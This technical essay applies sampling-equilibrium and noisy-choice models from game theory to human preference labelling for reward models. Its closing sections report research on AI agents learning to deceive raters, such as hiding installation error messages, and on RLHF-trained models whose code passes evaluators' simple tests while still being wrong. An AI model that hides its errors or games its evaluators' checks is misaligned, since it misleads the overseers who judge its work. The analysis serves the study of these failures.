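Sampling equilibrium was tested with samples of two to ten observations and fitted best with seven. Selten had picked seven in advance because of George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. Separate trials fitted best with six trials of each action. Quantal response equilibrium used the same rationality parameter $\beta$ for all games and fitted best with a value of 8.84. Impulse balance ranked first, followed by separate trials, sampling equilibrium, quantal response and Nash. The first three were close together and well ahead of the other two.

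### The corrections of 2011

This ranking did not hold when Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalysed the data and corrected several errors in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. They found that Nash equilibrium fits worst and the other four models fit about equally well.

In their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but thought the claim that the models fit "equally well" was too strong. They reran the comparisons with a permutation test, which makes weaker assumptions about how the errors are distributed. Both sampling models fit significantly better than quantal response over all twelve games. The separate-trials model also did so in the constant-sum games alone, and impulse balance did so only in the other six games. Quantal response did not fit significantly better than any of these three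 models in any comparison. They counted results up to the 10% level as significant, which is lenient for a claim about which model is better.

The reply also gives estimates of $\beta$ from the reanalysis of the Bonn games and data from earlier experiments. They all lie between 0 and 3.62, so 8.84 was much too high. A player who faces a gap of a quarter of a point picks the better action 90% of the time at a $\beta$ of 8.84, but only 56% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1.

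Solving the equilibrium equations again shows how much this matters. The last column of the table gives the squared distance from each game's average behaviour, averaged over the twelve games, so it leaves out differences between groups.

| Model | Up, first game | Left, first game | Squared distance, all games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.0253 |
| Quantal response, $\beta=8.84$ | 7.0% | 88.2% | 0.0212 |
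| Quantal response, $\beta=1$ | 4.3% | 62.8% | 0.0050 |
| Sampling, 7 observations | 5.7% | 66.4% | 0.0061 |
| Sampling, 12 observations | 9.0% | 70.5% | 0.0035 |
| Students' choices | 7.9% | 69.0% | |

With a $\beta$ of 1, quantal response fits slightly better than sampling with seven observations. Sampling with twelve observations, which is outside the range Selten and Chmura tried, fits better than either. Sampling therefore fits better when each model has a suitable parameter, but its advantage is small compared with the variation between groups, which is about 0.006 on the same scale by Selten and Chmura's figures. The data also give no strong reason to think that people use seven observations in particular.

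All of these models also fail to predict a difference in behaviour between two related games. Selten and Chmura built each of the other six games from a constant-sum game by adding a constant to some payoffs, which left the payoff difference between a player's two actions unchanged. Nash equilibrium, logit quantal response and sampling equilibrium all predict the same behaviour in both games of a pair. So does the sampling logit equilibrium, because it uses only those payoff differences. But the share of left choices fell from 69% in the first game to 56% in its partner. The differences in the other five pairs were 8 percentage points or less. One possible reason is that the altered games allow some cooperation, which players in a similar pilot game said they had attempted.

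### Retuning the noise for every game

Selten and Chmura found a much worse fit for quantal response equilibrium than earlier studies had, which they attribute to those studies estimating $\beta$ separately for each game. A model of a two-by-two game has to predict only two shares, so a parameter fitted to that game does, in their words, "half the job". They used the same $\beta$ for every game because there is no theory of how it should change from one game to the next.

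The same issue came up in games about a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where each person gains by taking more but everyone's taking reduces what is left. *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (2015) applies the separate-trials model, which has no parameter to fit, to earlier experiments on these games. The model reproduces the single-peaked distribution of choices, the lasting differences between people, and their persistent use of strictly dominated actions, which pay less than some alternative whatever the others do. Logit quantal response fits these patterns equally well if its parameter can vary between games, but less well than the sampling model if the parameter must stay the same.

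This is evidence that people act on small samples, but ones in which they try each action separately. In the sampling logit equilibrium, people judge every action against the same sample, so they choose dominated actions only because of logit noise.

### Whether noisy choice can fit anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raise a more fundamental objection than that one parameter can be retuned. If quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted errors can match the choices in any single game, a good fit to one game is no evidence for the model.

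The usual reply is to restrict the errors. Friedman (2022) notes in *Stochastic Equilibria* that most applications use logit choice, which assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action. Any model with such errors predicts that people choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower payoff, and that raising an action's payoff while the others stay fixed makes people choose it more often. Both predictions can be tested.

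The first Bonn game shows how this can fail. When 69% of column players go left, up earns 2.4 points less than down on average, so the model predicts that fewer than half the row players choose up. When 7.9% of row players choose up, left earns 0.13 points more than right, so the model predicts that more than half the column players go left. Both predictions hold. If 60% of row players had chosen up against the same opponents, no value of $\beta$ could have fit the data, and neither could any other error distribution that treats the two actions alike.

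The restriction resolves the objection, but it also rules out some real behaviour. If people have correct beliefs and choose between two options, a majority cannot favour the worse one under this restriction. So if most people do choose the worse option, either their beliefs must be wrong or their errors must affect the two options differently.

### Asking people what they believe

Even with the restriction, choices in one game may not show where the noise comes from. Friedman compared two families of models for games like those in Bonn, where one player wants the two players' actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In one family, beliefs are correct and choices are noisy. In the other, beliefs vary around the truth and people choose the best action given their belief. Friedman proved that the two families allow exactly the same patterns of choice within any one such game.

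Suppose a player earns 20 for going right when the opponent goes up or left when the opponent goes down, and nothing otherwise. The player goes right in four rounds out of five. The player might always put the chance of up at 60%, which makes right the better action, and go left once by mistake. Or the player might put the chance at 70% in four rounds and 40% in the fifth, and make no mistakes. Asking for the player's belief in each round would distinguish these explanations, which produce the same choices.

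Changing the size of the payoffs is another way to separate noisy beliefs from noisy choice. Doubling every payoff does not change the best response to any sample, so a model with noisy beliefs and exact choice predicts no change in behaviour. A logit model with a fixed noise level predicts that choices become less noisy. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no such effect in matching games, and Friedman's noisy-belief model predicts behaviour across games with different payoff scales better than logit quantal response does. Other experiments did find effects, though mostly in games with several steps of reasoning or with very large changes in payoffs.

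Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked participants directly for their beliefs. Their main treatment had 110 students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The students first played a set of two-by-two games, each against a random opponent. They then played the games again, and before each choice stated the probability that a randomly chosen opponent from the first stage had taken a particular action. This second stage included six games that differed only in one of the row player's payoffs, and each appeared five times.

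Friedman and Ward paid students for accurate beliefs as well as for their choices. The beliefs were about choices already on record, so the correct answer did not change. The students never got feedback, so they could not learn from results. They saw games more than once, but never the same game twice within three rounds.

The students' beliefs still changed. For a given game, the highest and lowest of a student's five answers differed by an average of 25 percentage points for row players and 21 for column players. Removing each student's own trend over time reduced these figures only to 21 and 18.

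Friedman and Ward tested whether students held steady beliefs and just reported them carelessly. If so, the variation in a student's reports would be unrelated to what the student did next. They compared each column player's reports with that player's own average for the game. A report one point higher went with a change of between 0.4 and 1 point in the probability of choosing a given action, even for beliefs at least 30 points from the level at which the two actions are equally good. Friedman and Ward conclude that the underlying beliefs are noisy, but this assumes that students choose on the basis of a belief. A student who first leaned towards an action and then reported a belief to justify it would produce a similar pattern, though students very rarely revised a belief once they had entered it.

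The choices were noisy as well. Row players chose the best action given their stated belief only 64% of the time, and column players 85% of the time.

To compare the two sources, Friedman and Ward switched each one off in turn. To remove the noise in beliefs, they replaced a student's five answers for a game with the median answer, and predicted choices from a noise level fitted to that student. To remove the noise in choices, they kept all five answers and assumed that the student always chose the best action given each answer. They then measured how far each prediction was from the share of rounds in which the student actually took the action:

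| Prediction | Average error, row players | Average error, column players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy choices only | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noisy beliefs only | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Uniformly random choice | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Four column players account for much of the gap in the last column. They almost always chose the worse action given their own stated belief, perhaps because they misunderstood the game. Without them, noisy beliefs do slightly better than noisy choices for column players, with errors of 0.09 and 0.10. The prediction from beliefs alone also has no fitted parameter for these players, while the one from noisy choices has a noise level fitted to each student. Friedman and Ward's conclusion that the two sources matter equally therefore doesn't overstate the role of noisy beliefs, and may slightly understate it.

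It is less clear that small samples cause this noise. The students saw no one else's choices, so any sample must have come from memory or imagination. Friedman and Ward mention sampling from memory as a possible cause, along with evidence building up gradually as a person thinks, and uncertainty about one's own reasoning. Their experiment was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

Column players' beliefs were also wrong on average. In all six games, they greatly overestimated how strongly row players would favour the action with the more eye-catching payoff. Row players' beliefs showed no clear bias. Friedman and Ward suggest that column players consider only what the row player obviously wants, while row players also consider how their opponent will respond to it. A random sample of real choices would give the right share on average, so sampling error does not explain this bias.

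Asking people to state their beliefs may change their behaviour. A further 54 students played both stages without stating beliefs, and their choices did not change between stages. In the main treatment, row players' choices shifted once they had to state a belief, but column players' choices barely changed, so Friedman and Ward rely mainly on column players to test how beliefs relate to choices.

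Allowing noise in both choices and beliefs makes a model harder to refute. In one of the six games, Friedman and Ward calculate that noisy choices alone can account for 15% of all possible combinations of the two players' choice shares, and noisy beliefs alone can account for the same 15%. A model with both, and only general restrictions on each, can account for 51%. The sampling logit equilibrium makes much narrower predictions, because its only parameters are the sample size and the noise level. But if both were fitted separately to each two-by-two game, there would be two parameters for two observed shares, and a close fit would be very weak evidence for the model. A useful test has to hold the parameters fixed across games or measure beliefs separately.

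The experiments support small samples and noisy choice separately better than they support the sampling logit equilibrium, which combines them and was not fitted to any of their data. In simple repeated games, people's beliefs vary from one round to the next, and their choices vary even when their beliefs do not. Sample size is much less certain, since the estimates for sampling equilibrium in the 2011 reanalysis ran from 1 to 12. The players in Bonn and at Columbia also knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them and only had to judge what someone else would do.

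## What the model predicts for a single rater

A rater is uncertain about how good an answer is and has to judge that from the text. Unlike a payoff in a population game, an answer's quality doesn't depend on what anyone else does. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines small samples with logit choice for population games and does not discuss raters. The mapping to raters and the worked examples below extend that model and are not the paper's results. Nobody appears to have fitted the model to preference labels.

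### From a crowd of players to one reader

Players in Osawa's model sample other people's actions, so a literal translation would have raters look at how other raters voted. Raters who work independently can't see those votes, and the votes wouldn't change the value of either answer anyway. Osawa's two premiums both depend on how payoffs change with the population's behaviour, so here both are zero and the rule reduces to ordinary logit choice. Taken literally, the model predicts no distortion for raters who work alone.

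A more useful version keeps the two steps, a small sample followed by a noisy choice, and changes what people sample.

| | Player in a population game | Rater working alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person samples | Other people's actions | Claims, passages or remembered standards |
| Payoff | Earnings, which depend on what others do | The value the rater would assign after full inspection |
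| Population | Everyone playing the game | Everyone who might label the pair |
| Effect of a choice | Changes what the next person will sample | Leaves both answers as they are |

The list includes remembered standards because a rater who reads every word may still recall only a few of the things that make an answer good.

Money plays little part in this payoff. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, for example, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid each participant $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, regardless of which answers the participant preferred. Raters also seldom find out whether a choice was right, so in the model they can't learn from results. If raters were paid for agreeing with each other, each rater's payoff would again depend on the others' choices. A later section covers that case.

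Let $c$ stand for the content of the two answers. A rater draws a sample $s$ from $c$ and perceives a gap $D(s)$, which equals the true gap $\Delta$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. The share of raters who choose A is

$$P(A)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid c)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D(s)}{\eta}\right)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\eta}\right)\right].$$

The population's choices appear only on the left side of this equation, whereas in a game they appear on both sides. There is therefore no equilibrium condition, and the model predicts one share for each pair of answers, without the tipping points and rival conventions of the app game.

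The remaining model is close to Thurstone's. It combines a roughly Gaussian error from sampling, which can differ in size from pair to pair, with a logistic error from choice. Even researchers who start from Thurstone's model often don't let the size of the error vary between pairs. For example, *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), a paper on listening tests, presents Thurstone's formula but then uses Bradley–Terry.

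### What raters read

Suppose an answer's value is the average quality of its claims, and claim quality has a standard deviation of 4, in units of the noise level. A rater who checks $k$ claims at random and averages their quality makes an error with a standard deviation of about $4/\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 for four claims and 1 for sixteen. An answer is finite, unlike Osawa's crowd, so the error disappears once the rater has checked every claim.

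Reading data give this picture some support. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with two answers each and had three people judge each pair. They blurred the text, so participants had to uncover it with the mouse. Participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. In 54% of trials, they went back to text they had already read, and they returned to the answer they eventually chose more often (38%) than to the one they rejected (25%).

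So raters do judge from part of the text, but that part isn't random. If serious mistakes tend to come late in an answer, a reader who stops early will miss them, which biases the judgment in a consistent direction. How much raters read also varies a great deal between tasks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters spent 419 seconds on an ordinary choice between two long answers. They took only 9% longer when they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, which suggests that they were already reading closely.

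### Symmetric error shrinks majorities but never reverses them

Suppose A is better, so that $\Delta$ is positive, and a rater is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the gap by $e$. The average chance of choosing A is then

$$\frac12\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta+e}{\eta}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-e}{\eta}\right)\right]=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sinh(\Delta/\eta)}{\cosh(\Delta/\eta)+\cosh(e/\eta)}.$$

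This follows from writing $\sigma(z)$ as $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$ and adding the two hyperbolic tangents. The numerator of the last fraction is positive whenever $\Delta$ is positive, regardless of the error. The denominator is smallest at $e=0$, where the formula gives the full-information share $\sigma(\Delta/\eta)$, and it grows with the error. A larger error therefore moves the share closer to one half, but the share never reaches it.

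Any error distribution that is symmetric around zero is a mixture of such plus-and-minus pairs, so the result holds for all such distributions. Most raters still choose the better answer, however badly they misjudge the gap, as long as their errors are symmetric. Osawa's formula for two actions gives the same direction, but only as an approximation for large samples, whereas this result is exact for symmetric errors of any size.

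With a noise level of 1 and a true gap of 2, 88.1% of fully informed raters choose A. The table shows the model's predictions when the baseline answer is easy to judge and A's claims vary as above.

| Claims of A checked | Standard deviation of error | Share choosing A | Gap a reward model fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 67.6% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.5% | 1.24 |
| 16 | 1 | 84.5% | 1.69 |
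| All | 0 | 88.1% | 2.00 |

Reading one answer less carefully than the other doesn't bias the result either. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that people who saw two answers side by side read the left one faster. Faster reading could make judgments of the left answer less reliable, but if the errors are symmetric, two equally good answers would still be chosen equally often, so a preference for one position must have another cause.

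Symmetry is a strong assumption, however. It is reasonable when an answer's value is an average over many claims, some better than they look and some worse, but not when the answer has one fatal mistake that most readers miss, because most raters then err in the same direction.

### Equal error everywhere is mostly harmless

If every pair has an error with a standard deviation of 2, a reward model fits true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 as 0.61, 1.24 and 2.62. Each fitted gap is between 0.61 and 0.66 times the true gap, so the fitted scores are roughly the true values scaled down by a constant factor.

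Xing's *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) is the closest published work to this analysis. Xing starts from a theory of how people ration attention and assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the true gap times an attention multiplier, plus a term for defaults such as a liking for familiar formats. If there are no defaults and the multiplier is the same for every pair, Bradley–Terry recovers the true values times that multiplier. The sampling model explains why the multiplier would be below 1 and how its size depends on how much of each answer the rater has checked.

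Developers can still cancel uniform shrinkage by lowering the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ under other noise curves, including Thurstone's, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows. Uniform noise also doesn't prevent developers from finding good answers. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) consider a procedure that compares every pair in a set of answers once, with Bradley–Terry noise, and picks the answer with the most wins. They prove that its expected shortfall from the truly best answer approaches zero as the set grows.

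By Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of the multiplier. For small gaps, an error with a standard deviation of 2 gives a multiplier of about 0.61, so a developer needs about 2.7 times as many labels.

### When one answer is harder to check than another

Error distorts preference labels more when it is uneven across comparisons. Suppose answer A is better than a baseline C by 2, but its merits are hard to check, so raters judge the gap with an error of standard deviation 2. Answer B is better than C by only 1.5, but that gap is obvious to anyone. Raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B.

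| Comparison | True gap | Full-information share | Standard deviation of error | Actual share | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over C | 2 | 88.1% | 2 | 77.5% | 1.24 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0 | 81.8% | 1.50 |

Most raters choose correctly in both comparisons, but the reward model still ranks B above A. Training then amplifies the error. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the trained model writes B in 74% of the cases where it writes one of the two. If it were trained on the true values, it would write A in 88% of those cases.

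If raters check sixteen of A's claims instead of four, A's fitted score rises to 1.69 and the order is right again.

Comparing A with B directly can also help. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when Bradley–Terry has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. With an error of standard deviation 2, A beats B 57.5% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 67.5% of its comparisons and B wins 62.1%, so A ranks first.

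This remedy fails when A is harder still to judge. With an error of standard deviation 4, A beats B 54.6% of the time and C 67.6%, an average of 61.1%. B averages 63.6% because it beats C much more often than A does. B therefore ranks first even though most raters prefer A to each of its rivals. Xing constructs a similar reversal by giving each of three pairs a different attention multiplier.

### Telling hidden differences from small ones

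A 77.5% share could come from a true gap in value of 1.24 that raters see perfectly, or from a gap of 2 that they see poorly. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and proves that choice shares alone are not enough to separate value, attention and defaults. The distinction matters most for subtle faults, where the difference in value may be large but hard to notice.

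Comparing several pairs can reveal uneven error. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the example with an error of standard deviation 2, the first two add up to 1.80, but the log-odds of A over C are 1.24.

Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. The mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, they made up 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. The departure from Bradley–Terry is therefore probably real but small, at least for votes pooled by model. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which may take more attention to judge.

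Xing acknowledges that limited attention is only one possible cause, because the votes also pool different prompts and different people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how much pooling can matter. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. The last figure may be low because KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, or because some people want fruit and the rest want chocolate, and neither group finds the choice difficult. Si tested both explanations on this experiment and on one about the similarity of images, and differences between people explained the data better in both.

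Some of the best evidence for pair-specific difficulty comes from choices about money. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that options are hard to compare when each is better in some respects, and they measure this difficulty for products, lotteries and delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. Neither near-indifference nor differences between people fully accounted for the pattern. If the same is true of comparing answers, labels should be noisier when one answer is more accurate and the other clearer than when one answer is better on both counts.

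*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends comparing answers to different prompts, because such pairs differ more in value on average and so raters should make fewer mistakes. This argument assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap in value. But an answer about tax law and a poem have very little in common, which makes them harder to compare by Shubatt and Yang's account. Cross-prompt pairs therefore improve labels only if the gap in value grows faster than the difficulty of the comparison.

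### Choosing the best of several answers

Among equally good answers, one can gain from being hard to judge only if it has at least two rivals.

If four answers are equally good and the noise level is 1, fully informed raters pick each one 25% of the time. Suppose instead that raters judge three of them exactly and the fourth with an error of standard deviation 1. A rater who overrates the fourth answer by 1 picks it 47.5% of the time, and a rater who underrates it by 1 picks it 10.9% of the time. Overrating therefore raises the rate by 22.5 points, while underrating lowers it by only 14.1. Averaged over all errors, raters pick the fourth answer 28.6% of the time and each of the others 23.8%.

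This variance premium can make a worse answer the most common first choice. If the fourth answer is worse than the others by 0.2, raters still pick it 25.3% of the time, against 24.9% for each of the others. Symmetric error can produce this reversal among four answers, though it cannot reverse a majority between two.

Whether the premium reaches the reward model depends on how developers process the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert a ranking of several answers into pairs. Suppose a rater forms one impression of each answer and then ranks all four with logit noise. The relative order of any two answers doesn't depend on the other two, so the fourth answer ranks above each equally good answer exactly half the time. Converting the whole ranking into its six pairs therefore removes the premium. If developers instead ask only for the best answer and record it as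 beating the other three, the fourth answer wins 54.6% of its recorded comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.18 higher than the equally good answers.

When a rater ranks four answers, misjudging one of them affects all three pairs that contain it, so the six pairs from that ranking carry less information than six separate judgments.

The premium also assumes that raters take their impressions at face value. The people in Shubatt and Yang's model allow for their own uncertainty, which can put hard-to-judge answers at a disadvantage instead. Suppose such a person can see that one answer beats a second but has no idea how a third compares with either. The person picks the first answer because it is better than at least one other, even if the third is the best. Both models predict balanced errors in pairs, so only choices among three or more answers would show which describes raters better.

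### Predictions for labels

How often raters agree with themselves depends on whether the sampling error persists from one reading to the next. With a true gap of 2 and an error of standard deviation 2, a rater who rereads and makes a new, independent error gives the same label twice 65% of the time. If the first error persists, perhaps because the rater remembers it, the figure is 78%. A rater with choice noise but no sampling error would agree 79% of the time, so high self-agreement does not rule out large sampling errors.

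*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Any model with choice noise would predict more agreement for stronger preferences, but a difference of this size could be chance in so small a sample. The overall figure matches raters who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish whether the other 20% comes from sampling or noisy choice.

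A rater's condition may also change between sessions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions shift a rater's judgments systematically. Labels from one session would then share an error, whereas in the sampling model raters draw a new sample for every pair.

Measuring the effect of reading time requires an experiment. de Langis and colleagues found that raters agreed more when they reread answers, which fits the model, but less when they spent longer reading. People probably spend longer on pairs that are hard to decide, so the second finding doesn't show that extra time makes labels worse. A fair test would assign reading time at random and measure whether extra time increases majorities most for the answers that are hardest to check. If extra time only made raters choose more carefully, it should help just as much on easy-to-check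 pairs with the same true gap.

The table gives the predictions for pairwise labels with symmetric error. The figures are for the example with a true gap of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 2.

| Change | Effect on labels | Effect on fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More reading time | Majorities grow towards the full-information share, most where answers are hard to check | Gaps widen, and wrong rankings can correct themselves |
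| Harder pairs with the same true gap | Majorities shrink towards one half but do not reverse | Little harm if all pairs are equally hard; possible reordering if only some are |
| Repeated labels from the same rater | Self-agreement of 65% with fresh errors and 78% with persistent ones | No correction unless the rater reads more of the answers |
| More raters | The share settles at 77.5%, not 88.1% | A more precise estimate of 1.24 instead of the true 2 |

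## Flaws that raters miss

Symmetric errors never reverse a majority between two answers, but one serious mistake that most raters miss can.

### One false claim among twenty

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and one is seriously false, such as a wrong dose in a page of medical advice. The other answer is plainer, has no mistakes and is easy to judge. The flawed answer is better by 1 on the qualities anyone can see, but the false claim takes away 3, so the true gap is −2. At a noise level of 1, 12% of raters who check everything choose the flawed answer.

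Now suppose each rater checks five of the twenty claims at random. A quarter of raters find the false one. If they scale up from one false claim in five to four in twenty, they apply a penalty of 12 and perceive a gap of −11. The other raters perceive a gap of 1. The average is $0.75\times1+0.25\times(-11)=-2$, so the estimate is unbiased. Yet the flawed answer gets 55% of all choices, because 73% of the raters who see no error choose it and almost none of the others do.

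For a rater who checks $k$ claims, the chance of choosing the flawed answer is

$$P_k=\left(1-\frac{k}{20}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\right)+\frac{k}{20}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-60/k}{\eta}\right).$$

| Claims checked | Raters who miss the error | Share choosing the flawed answer | Gap a reward model fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 75% | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 70% | 51.2% | 0.05 |
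| 7 | 65% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 50% | 36.9% | −0.54 |
| 15 | 25% | 21.8% | −1.28 |
| 20 | 0% | 11.9% | −2.00 |

Most raters choose the flawed answer until they check seven claims. The result changes little if raters who find the error count it only once instead of scaling it up. In that case, 58% choose the flawed answer after checking five claims, and raters need to check eight before the majority is right.

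Less noise in the choice makes the reversal worse, because raters who check five claims act more reliably on a misleading sample. At a noise level of 0.5, they choose the flawed answer 66% of the time, compared with 2% for raters who check everything.

Majority voting also makes the distortion worse. The flawed answer wins 57% of the time with three raters and about 83% of the time with 101. At least one of three raters finds the error 58% of the time, and could tell the others if they shared notes instead of voting. Training then amplifies the distortion. If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer and $\lambda=0.25$, a fitted gap of 0.19 leads it to write the flawed answer 68% of the time after training.

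Raters could allow for errors they haven't found. Suppose they know that half of such answers contain one false claim. After a rater checks five claims and finds them sound, the chance that the rest contain an error is 43%, which lowers the perceived gap from 1 to −0.29. Only 35% of raters then choose the flawed answer. But an answer with no error, which really is better by 1, now gets only 43% of choices, so allowing for hidden errors removes the reversal for the flawed answer but creates one for the sound answer.

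### Beliefs about what happened out of sight

What raters assume about the part they can't see is central to a model by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their raters judge an AI agent that does a task in several steps. What really happened is $s$, with total value $G(s)$, and the rater sees only $o$, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about what happened and makes a logit choice between the expected values:

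$$P(o \text{ beats } o')=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o)}[G]-\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o')}[G]}{\eta}\right).$$

If each $s$ always produces the same observation, a reward model with unlimited labels learns how good $s$ looks, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

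The first is overestimation error and the second is underestimation error. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it is actually worse and has a lower average underestimation error, meaning it gives up value to make a good impression.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install the software CUDA and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −9, and no attempt 0. If installation works half the time, installing honestly is worth 0.5 on average and hiding errors is worth −1.5. A rater who sees no message about CUDA can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they will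 value the empty log at −0.9 and the policy of hiding errors at 2.55. Training on such labels teaches the agent to hide errors. The rater will prefer honest installation only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 56%.

Suspicious raters can also lead training to reward the wrong behaviour. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, but the agent can add a long report. If raters take silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation, training favours the report, even though the user would rather not see it.

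Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two failures must occur whenever training on partial observations picks a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't the one that looks best. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good it looks on average. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-},$$

where the bars are averages. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger. Either $\bar E^{+}$ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^{-}$ has fallen, which is overjustification.

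The theorem assumes unlimited labels, logit choice, and observations fully determined by what happened. It also assumes that raters' beliefs don't already account for the policy's habits. If raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure.

Some evidence suggests that real raters' beliefs matter in this way. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that priming people about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. A rater who trusts a self-driving car may prefer a short route along a cliff, while a more doubtful rater may prefer the detour. However, these beliefs are about what the agent will do next, not what it has hidden.

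A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could account for them in the reward model. In simulations of their two examples, Lang and colleagues found that doing so produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth case, the labels didn't contain enough information to show how bad a hidden error was.

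### Random samples and chosen ones

Random sampling and partial observation mislead raters in different ways. In the example with 20 claims, the perceived gap averages −2 over all possible samples, so $G_{\text{obs}}$ gives the right gap, but most raters choose the worse answer. In Lang and colleagues' examples, every rater sees the same log and is wrong about it on average.

The policy in their model can also affect what raters see. When raters check claims at random, the position of a false claim doesn't matter. But if all raters read only the first 15 claims, much as participants in the study by de Langis and colleagues tended to skip the later parts of answers, they all miss an error in the eighteenth claim. In that case 73% choose the flawed answer, compared with 22% if each rater had checked 15 claims at random. Training on these labels rewards answers whose errors come late, even if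 the policy has no intent to deceive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people with limited time. In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether it was right. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments and compared outputs from before and after reinforcement learning.

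They trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model built from judgments of such arguments and the other with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had no suitable human judgments of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that the dataset had for each problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

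The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall. The evaluators spent slightly longer checking the trained models' programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

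A handful of tests out of 34 is a small sample, but this one was far from random. Training had fitted the programs to the kind of test that people write. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. If the evaluator had drawn three of those tests at random, the program would have passed all three no more than about 2% of the time.

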